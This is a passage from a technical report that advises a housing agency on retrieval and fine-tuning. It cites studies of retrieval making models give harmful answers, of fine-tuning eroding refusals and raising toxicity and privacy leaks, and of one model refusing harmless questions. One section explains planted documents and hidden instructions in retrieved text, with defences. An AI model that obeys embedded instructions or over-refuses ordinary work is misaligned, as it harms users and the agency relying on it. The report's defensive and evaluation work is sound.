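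Software can test whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question before the model replies. On 115 difficult examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this with 93% accuracy without seeing the correct answer. Combining such a judgement with a measure of the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models chose to answer.

Newer models seem better at noticing when they lack information. *IRB* (2026) found that frontier models often recognised irrelevant passages and declined to answer, and it identified search as the main limit on accuracy. But *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found large differences among 27 models. It used a collection built from a wiki about the game Minecraft as it stood in March 2025, with 700 questions that the collection could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later.

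A single search made models significantly more likely to admit that they didn't know in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Allowing up to two more searches undid some of this effect, significantly reducing admissions in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding both query rewriting and reranking also reduced admissions in all 12 models tested. These additions may still be useful, but the agency should measure their effect both on questions that can be answered from its rulebook and on those that can't.

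Some models even answered that the new feature didn't exist. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it wasn't a recognised item and so gave no protection. If the agency opens a hardship fund on Monday but doesn't update its index until the end of the month, a tenant who asks about the fund in between might be told that it doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues found that neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at indicating that they lacked the information to answer, so their results give little reason to expect an upgrade to solve this.

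A misleading passage is harder to handle than a missing one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited a correct passage so that it supported a wrong answer and placed it among other retrieved passages. Three small models told to decline when unsure still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A check for conflicts cut the answer rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. An old version of a rule left in the agency's index would have much the same effect. Staff should remove superseded rules from the index or have the software filter them out by date.

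Passages can also conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. For example, the agency may offer a more generous rent reduction than national rules require, and the model may quote the national figure. Banerjee and colleagues tested this kind of conflict by adding a statement that contradicted common knowledge to a long text. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. *IRB* reports that frontier models handled such conflicts well, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

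Even a correct answer may have the wrong citation. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, each answer depended on two separate statements in a long text, and the models had to cite both:

| Model | Cited the main statement | Cited the second statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |

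A letter with this fault might cite the page with the income limit but omit the page with the rule on whose income counts. An employee who checked the citation would find the matching figure on a real page and could still miss the error. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring a separate citation for every figure and condition. Asking for citations also raised accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on very long texts, but it didn't help GPT-OSS-120B.

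### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that most of the models they tested were less safe when answering with Wikipedia passages than when answering from memory. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers.

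They also checked whether the paragraphs themselves were unsafe. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B flagged at least one paragraph in it. The table gives the share of unsafe answers:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
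| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Unsafe documents made every model more dangerous, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the overall share of unsafe answers with retrieval was therefore

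$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% = 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

compared with 0.3% without documents. About 82% of the unsafe answers came from safe documents, so removing every unsafe paragraph would have left most of the problem in place.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from memory, although it had been told to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses prompts without documents, carries over poorly to a task that looks like summarising sources.

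Three models showed little change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safe in both conditions, and Zephyr was already very unsafe. Gemma-7B looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even when the answer was in the paragraphs.

The definition of harm includes unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, which is broad for an agency that gives advice. An assistant that explains eviction notices from official guidance may be doing its job. The broad definition can't account for the whole rise in unsafe answers, because Llama-3-8B gave them in seven of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

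These models date from 2024 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five others, all small open models, on 346 harmful questions. They supplied the documents directly, so the quality of search couldn't affect the result. The table shows how often each model's reply contained the harmful information that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Unrelated documents |
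|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three guard models also classified the replies as safe or unsafe. Their rates of unsafe replies were lower than these figures but followed a similar pattern. All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents were related but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen was clearly less safe. One Qwen reply supplied the information right after a statement that the documents didn't contain it.

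The newer study therefore confirms that retrieval can lead models to give harmful answers, but harmless documents had this effect in only some models. The studies may disagree partly because they define harmless differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser confirmed that their related documents didn't answer the question, whereas An and colleagues only screened theirs for unsafe content, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have helped answer it. Unrelated documents produced the safest replies, which suggests that a longer prompt alone doesn't weaken refusals.

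Some of that safety is accidental, because models given unrelated documents often declined when they couldn't find the answer, without recognising that the request was dangerous. The same model might comply if search found a better document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. Neither study shows that the agency's own model is safe, so the agency should repeat its refusal tests with retrieval switched on.

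### Planted documents, hidden instructions and leaks

These failures can happen without an attacker. Retrieval also makes new attacks possible, because anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the answers.

The simplest attack is to plant a document with false information. Setiawan's experiment shows how much a single altered passage can affect a model, at least a small one. The agency's best defence is to control its sources. Only named employees should be able to add rules to the index, and the software should record where each passage came from and who approved it. Tenants' letters and attachments should stay out of that index. The model may need to read an attachment to answer the tenant who sent it, but the text shouldn't appear in anyone else's reply.

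A document can also contain instructions to the model, perhaps in text that a human reader wouldn't notice. The model receives the agency's instructions, the tenant's email and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow a command wherever it appears. The software should mark retrieved text and emails as data, and the system prompt should tell the model never to follow instructions in them. Both steps can fail because the model still has to interpret the markings correctly, so the agency should also limit what the assistant can do. If the assistant can only write drafts, a hidden instruction can still spoil a letter, but it can't make the assistant send the letter or change a tenant's record.

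A retrieval system can leak private text if its collection contains any. If the agency indexed its case notes, a question about one flat could bring up the notes on a neighbour's debts, and the model might repeat them. Instructing the model not to reveal private text is a weak defence. Applying access rights during the search is much safer, because the software then retrieves only notes on the case at hand and the model never receives the rest.

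Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend protecting several points at once. Besides curating the collection, a developer can filter incoming requests, retrieved passages and finished answers. A filter on the agency's finished drafts could check for names, addresses and account numbers that don't belong to the tenant who wrote in. When staff delete a tenant's file, the software must also remove from the index the passages and vectors it made from that file, or a later search could still find them.

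## Side effects of the training methods compared

The side effects of training can appear in any answer, unlike the effects of retrieval. SFT, reinforcement fine-tuning and distillation can often teach the same task, so their side effects are a reason to choose one over the others.

### How much a model forgets

Forgetting here means a drop in scores on tasks that the new training didn't cover. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by SFT and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

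Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their older abilities, while those trained by SFT lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. SFT on chemistry involved the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping older abilities in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so size didn't help.

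Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap. They trained each model on one task, then tested it on the others, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The table gives the results for their two larger models in percentage points, and a negative loss means that the other scores improved:

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
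|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

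Llama's answers to ordinary chat requests originally beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This win rate fell to 0% after SFT on number puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

SFT doesn't have to do this much damage. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics. A mild SFT run raised its score from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on two older tests. Reinforcement learning reached 47.2% and lost 0.2 points on those tests. A harsh SFT run, with five epochs and a high learning rate, lost 6.4 points on them and also made the model worse at mathematics. These results come from one very small model. In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models never learned the task as well, even with more epochs.

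### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the starting and adapted models on prompts from the new task. The agency could calculate this from its own emails without testing every older skill.

Finding a measurement that tracks forgetting took hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small image classifier. It first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so several different answers could be right. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and checked what it had forgotten about clothing. A single curve based on KL divergence fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning and explained 96% (R²) of the variation in forgetting.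 Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

An example shows why the two methods end up at different distances. Suppose the agency's starting model can answer an email about a rent reduction in three ways. Answer A (probability 0.6) gives the correct amount and then the calculation, B (0.3) gives the calculation and then the correct amount, and C (0.1) gets the amount wrong.

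Training should get rid of C. If A and B keep their two-to-one ratio, the KL divergence of the adapted model from the starting model is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{0.6} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.3} = \ln\frac{1}{0.9} = 0.105$$

If staff always wrote their letters in the style of B, SFT would push the model towards B alone, at a cost of

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.3} = 1.204$$

Both adapted models are always right, but the second has moved more than 11 times as far from the starting model. A grader that checks only the amount rewards A and B equally, so reinforcement learning doesn't push the model away from A. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting one.

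The example and the proof put the adapted model first in the divergence. The forgetting results put the starting model first, which gives an infinite value if the adapted model never writes C. If the first adapted model still wrote C 1% of the time, and the second wrote A and C 1% of the time each, the divergences in that direction would be 0.14 and 2.33, which rank the two models in the same order as before.

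If distance causes forgetting, SFT on the closest correct answers should cause very little of it. In the digit task, the closest perfect set of labels could be calculated exactly, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT with well-chosen data can therefore beat reinforcement learning at limiting forgetting, although this test used only a small classifier.

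The KL rule is less reliable in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, SFT on the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 but a drop of only 11.9 points. Nie used a different measure of drift and found it almost identical after harsh SFT and after reinforcement learning, though one model had forgotten far more than the other. A high KL divergence is a useful warning, but older skills still need testing when it is low.

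### Learning from current answers

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and any of several differences between the two methods might explain why. For example, reinforcement learning trains on wrong answers as well as right ones, and it often includes a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of wrong answers on the chemistry task. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. Another trained on both right and wrong answers from sources other than the current model, and it behaved much like SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found little change, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Both groups conclude that on-policy data is the main reason for the difference in forgetting.

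The data also has to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the starting model once and used them for two epochs of SFT, the model still forgot a great deal. When they collected new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better. Collecting answers once per epoch takes less computation than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does. If the agency has a model reword the staff's letters for SFT, it could repeat the rewording with the current model before each epoch.

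This result is surprising because one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more than SFT. SFT corresponds to forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to reverse KL, which penalizes dropped options less.

Chen and colleagues explored this with a simulation in which one bell curve represented old abilities and another represented the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to move away from the old abilities to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. When the model had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new task. They think real language models are more like the second case. Even in that case, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was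 very far from anything the model already did.

The side effects of distillation probably depend on which model writes the training text. Training on a distant teacher's answers is ordinary SFT and carries the same risk. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, seems to do less damage. Nie used a model damaged by harsh SFT as the teacher for a fresh student, which wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's continuations. The student lost 1.6 points on the older tests, compared with the teacher's 6.4, and outperformed the teacher at mathematics.

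### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

A model can keep its old skills and still fail on unfamiliar versions of the new task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, argued that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, whereas what models learn by reinforcement learning carries over to cases outside it. If the government introduced a new formula for rent reductions and the agency's model had memorised the old one, the model might keep using the old formula even with the new one in the prompt.

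Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, argue that SFT does much better when its training answers suit the model. Their method rewrites expert answers before training:

1. Start with the expert's answer.
2. Have the starting model propose a new version, using the expert's answer as a guide.
3. Reject the new version if it is no longer correct or has lost the expert's facts.
4. Otherwise, accept it with a probability that depends on how natural it is for the starting model.
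5. Repeat from the latest accepted version.

If y is the current answer and y′ the proposed one, the probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_0(y' \mid x)\,\kappa(y \mid y')}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and κ(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The second factor corrects for versions that the procedure happens to propose more often. With enough repetitions, the answers follow the starting model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. In the rent example, that is the two-to-one mix of A and B. The practical version is an approximation that builds up each answer in blocks, because full convergence would take far too long.

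SFT on the rewritten answers performed about as well as the leading on-policy methods, and it often generalised better and caused less forgetting. When the new task was chemistry problems, models trained this way did better on both that task and older skills than models trained with ordinary SFT or a form of on-policy self-distillation.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a simpler example of how much the choice of training answers matters. SFT on the published solutions to a set of school mathematics problems cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it instead on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. These figures are for the trained task, not new kinds of problem, but SFT alone clearly didn't cause the drop.

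The slogan also leaves out an advantage of SFT, which lets a model learn from an expert's solution to a problem it always fails. Standard GRPO can't do this. The slogan is a fair warning about SFT on answers written in an unfamiliar style, but it is doubtful as a general rule about SFT.

### What happens to a model's confidence

The agency might want employees to spend more time on drafts that the model is unsure about. This works only if the model's confidence is informative. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

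SFT and reinforcement learning reward confidence differently. Suppose a model has to judge whether its answers to a certain kind of email are right, and 70% of them are. It says "yes" with probability q. The SFT loss on representative examples is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true rate. If a grader instead gives 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

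$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at q = 1. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

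| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

SFT greatly improved calibration. GRPO and DPO both slightly reduced the calibration error, and only DPO made the ranking worse, so these figures mostly don't support the abstract's claim that both methods made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so GRPO may have left existing overconfidence in place. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the researchers partly trained for SFT's improvement, which makes it less clearly a side effect.

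Better calibration can help a model decide when to look up documents. The SFT model got 95% of the benefit of retrieving documents for every question while doing so for only 58% of them.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens a model writes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems by SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The table shows how well confidence before any reasoning separated problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't, with 50% equal to chance. It also compares a vote among all of a model's attempts with a vote among the most confident 10%:

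| Training | Solved ranked above unsolved | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 52.6% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 64.4% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before it started reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. But its confidence in a finished answer was the most useful of the three models'. The distilled model's confidence was informative at the start, but later the model was more confident in wrong answers than right ones. The SFT model's confidence was most useful during reasoning, for abandoning poor attempts early.

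The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with the good results for SFT in the other study. Xie and colleagues trained the model to judge its answers, while Li and colleagues measured confidence from long reasoning learned from another model. The second study also covers only one starting model and mathematics. The agency should check the confidence score it plans to use, since a method that improves one kind can worsen another.

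### Toxicity, bias and privacy

When developers train chat models to reason, they often report only the gains in mathematics or coding. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for other changes by comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models made by SFT, GRPO-style reinforcement learning and distillation. The models were open and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

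For toxicity, each model had to continue about 1,200 offensive openings, and a classifier scored the results. For bias, each model had to agree or disagree with stereotyped statements. The "neutral" instructions in the table simply asked for a helpful assistant:

| Test | Ordinary models | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
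| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyping, instructions to ignore content rules | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |

When each reasoning model is compared with its own ordinary version, toxicity under neutral instructions rises most after GRPO, by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 18.0 for SFT and 0.3 for distillation. The distillation average includes two models that got about 11 points worse and two that improved. The column averages show toxicity rising most after SFT and stereotyping rising most after GRPO, but each column covers a different set of models. The SFT group includes versions of 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models that were already fairly toxic, while the GRPO group has smaller models that began with low scores.

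The evidence that GRPO increases bias is even weaker. Nearly all of the 14.4% average comes from one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which gave stereotyped answers 43.0% of the time. The other two models scored 0% and 0.2%. DeepScaleR's training started from DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which scored 39.0%, so most of the bias was probably there before the reinforcement learning began.

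SFT and distillation also overlap, because DeepSeek made its distilled models by SFT on R1's written answers. The audit is better evidence that training for reasoning can have these side effects than that any one method causes them.

Some changes after SFT look like a loss of the ability to follow instructions. Telling the SFT models not to use toxic language barely lowered their scores. They also declined more than 80% of requests to label simple actions "wrong" or "not wrong", compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models.

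The privacy results matter most to the agency because its prompts contain tenants' details. Kini and colleagues gave the models personal information about five people and three examples of refusing to reveal it, then asked for it. The ordinary models revealed it 22.4% of the time, the SFT models 82.7% and the distilled models 5.1%. But distillation also reduced the share of harmful requests that models resisted from 80% to 20%, much as ordinary SFT can weaken refusals.

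### Strength of the evidence

The evidence is much better for forgetting than for the other effects:

| Side effect | SFT | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Distillation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Often large with another source's answers, but avoidable | Usually small | Smaller when the student writes the text | Strong for SFT and reinforcement learning in models up to 8 billion parameters; limited for distillation |
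| Forgetting predicted by KL divergence | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Little tested | Moderate; strongest in a small classifier |
| Poor generalisation | Common with unfamiliar answers | Less common, but problems the model never solves teach it little | Depends on the teacher and prompts | Moderate and disputed |
| Unreliable confidence | Can improve greatly if trained for | Mixed | Informative early, misleading later | Moderate; few models and tasks |
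| Weaker refusals | Common, even with harmless data | Few direct comparisons | Common when training on teacher text | Strong for SFT; moderate for distillation; weak for reinforcement learning |
| More toxic text | Rose in every model in the audit | Rose in every model in the audit | Rose in two models, fell in two | Weak for ranking the methods |
| More stereotyping | Little change under neutral instructions | Large in one small model | Large in one small model | Weak |
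| Leaks of private details | Much worse when shown how to refuse | Not established | Better when shown how to refuse | Weak; one audit |

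## Testing an adapted model before release

An organisation can't learn from published studies how training has changed its own model. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields, 16 combinations in all. In 15 of them, the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. Training on code lowered the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, so knowing the training data isn't enough to predict how much the refusal rate will fall.

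### The order of the tests

The agency should work in this order:

1. Test the starting model before any training, and save every answer.
2. Train a control model on harmless data, with the same settings and the same number of examples.
3. Run the same tests, with the same judge, on the control and on the adapted model.
4. Test the whole assistant, with its standing instructions, documents and tools.

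Before seeing any results, a team should write down how much worse each score is allowed to get. People who have spent weeks on a model are tempted to loosen the limit afterwards.

The control helps find the cause of a problem. Suppose the starting model gives 3 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests and the adapted model gives 15. If the control gives 12, most of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself, and the agency should add refusals to the training data or train more gently. If the control gives 3, something in the staff's letters probably caused the increase, and the agency should reread them.

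*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes controls of this kind for 12 of its 13 training sets. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the misaligned model but with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general could explain the misaligned models' bad behaviour. For its own control, the agency could keep its 3,200 emails and replace the letters with replies that another model wrote and staff checked.

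Step 4 matters because adding search and instructions can cause errors in a model that passed every test on its own, or hide a fault in it. The agency should run the same emails with search on and off. If drafts go wrong only with search on, the fault is more likely to be in the index or the prompt than in the training. The agency should also test an email whose rule is missing from the index, one whose rule is outdated, and one with an attachment containing a hidden instruction. If the assistant can change records, the agency should test it on copies of them.

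### What to test

| What to test | Example for the agency | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The 100 reserved emails | More wrong rules or amounts |
| General ability | Public tests of knowledge and of following instructions | Lower scores |
| Harmful requests | Requests for dangerous or illegal help | More unsafe answers |
| Harmless requests that resemble them | How to kill mould, or get into one's own flat without keys | More refusals |
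| Honesty about uncertainty | An email that leaves out the tenant's income | More invented figures |
| Each language served | All of the above, checked by a fluent speaker | A bigger drop than in English |
| Prompts that look like the training data | Questions about money or medicine, written as tenants' emails | Bad answers that ordinary prompts don't produce |

The last row is included because emergent misalignment can go unnoticed until a prompt resembles the training data. A search program such as SURF can also find behaviors that nobody thought to test for.

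Publicly available safety tests can miss the failures that matter most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pushed it to discriminate between borrowers, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Without a baseline test, they would not have known that the starting model was already very bad at this. The agency should write a similar test, for example with pairs of emails that differ only in the tenant's surname.

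One set of harmful requests isn't enough to test whether an adapted model still refuses them. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both well-known public sets.

### How many prompts are enough

A clean result says less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

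$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

so 300 clean answers still allow a true rate of about 1%. If the test emails were typical of the agency's post, that could mean ten bad drafts a month. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts don't count as 300 trials, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

For the rise from 3 to 15 unsafe answers in 1,000, the difference is 1.2 percentage points. Its 95% interval, treating the two sets of answers as independent, is

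$$0.012 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.003 \times 0.997}{1000} + \frac{0.015 \times 0.985}{1000}}$$

or about 0.4 to 2.0 points. The rise is real, but it could be five times larger at one end of the range than at the other. With 300 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.7, and the agency couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

Testing both models on the same prompts gives a sharper comparison. Suppose two prompts get unsafe answers from both models, one gets an unsafe answer only from the starting model, and 13 get unsafe answers only from the adapted model. If training had made no difference, each of the 14 prompts where the models differ would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time. Nikkumbh and colleagues used this method, called McNemar's test, for each language and training run.

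None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Nikkumbh and colleagues found rises of 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points in Korean from three runs that differed only in the random seed, and other studies have found much wider gaps. The interval describes one trained model, which is fine if the agency will release that model, but it is little help in predicting how a new run on next year's letters would perform.

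The agency will also make many comparisons. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If one language gives a surprising result, the agency should test it again with new prompts before retraining the model.

### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read thousands of answers, so a judge model usually sorts them. If the judge catches a share s of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured rate is

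$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where p is the true rate. Suppose p is 5% both before and after training and s is 90%. If fine-tuning changes the model's style so that f rises from 1% to 6%, the measured rate goes from 5.5% to 10.2%, although the model is no less safe than before.

Something like this probably happened in the Korean tests by Nikkumbh and colleagues, where human readers found a smaller rise than the guard model did. The guard also began flagging more answers to harmless requests. Subtracting that increase would cut the measured rise from 12.7 points to 7.2, with an interval from 2.0 to 12.4. The correction is rough because nobody read those answers, and some may have been bad.

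Changing the judge may not help. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared four judges' verdicts with their own labels for 30 Korean answers. The guard they used matched their labels on 24 answers, and the others matched on 18, 20 and 22.

Human readers also disagree about which answers are unsafe. In a repeat of the experiment with IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the guard flagged 19.2% of the Korean answers before training and 40.3% afterwards, but only two of the four human readers found a rise. One reader marked more than half of the original model's answers unsafe, while the guard flagged about a fifth of the same answers. Readers need written rules and a few agreed examples before they start.

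The agency can learn a lot from reading a few answers if it picks the right ones. For their Tiny Aya test, Nikkumbh and colleagues gave two readers all 53 prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed and 97 of the other 238. The researchers counted each of the 97 about two and a half times to represent the prompts left out. The agency shouldn't tell its readers which model wrote which answer, though they may guess from its length.

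### Change, old faults and lost ability

A bad answer after training may be a fault the model always had, or a sign that it no longer understands the question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* presents EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items designed to distinguish these two cases. The items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Its developers ran the same items on each model before and after training, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. They excluded incoherent answers and reported general ability and refusals separately.

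Whether refusals are counted can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 20 wrong. After training, it declines 50 and gets 15 of the other 50 wrong. Its error rate has fallen from 20% to 15% if refusals are counted, but risen from 20% to 30% if they are excluded. EMERGE excludes refusals when it measures hallucination, since a refusal contains nothing to check, but counts them for dangerous requests, where refusing is the right answer.

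A single misalignment score also doesn't show what has gone wrong. Among eight models, some had nearly the same overall rate but quite different faults. An agency needs a different remedy for a model that has become more deceptive than for one that has become rude.

### What repair recovers and costs

SafeTune, the software that Seth and colleagues built, offers four kinds of repair. A weight patch is the quickest. The developer trains a safer copy of the starting model, or finds one, and adds the difference between the two to the fine-tuned weights:

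$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{safer}} - W_{\text{start}})$$

where α sets the strength. This takes seconds once both reference models exist. Protected retraining repeats the fine-tuning with an added safeguard, which takes hours and needs the original data. Unlearning trains the finished model against examples of harmful content, along with examples of what it should keep. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the internal signals while the model runs.

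The table gives the average share of harmful requests refused over seven tests:

| Model and training data | Before | Fine-tuned | Weight patch | Protected retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
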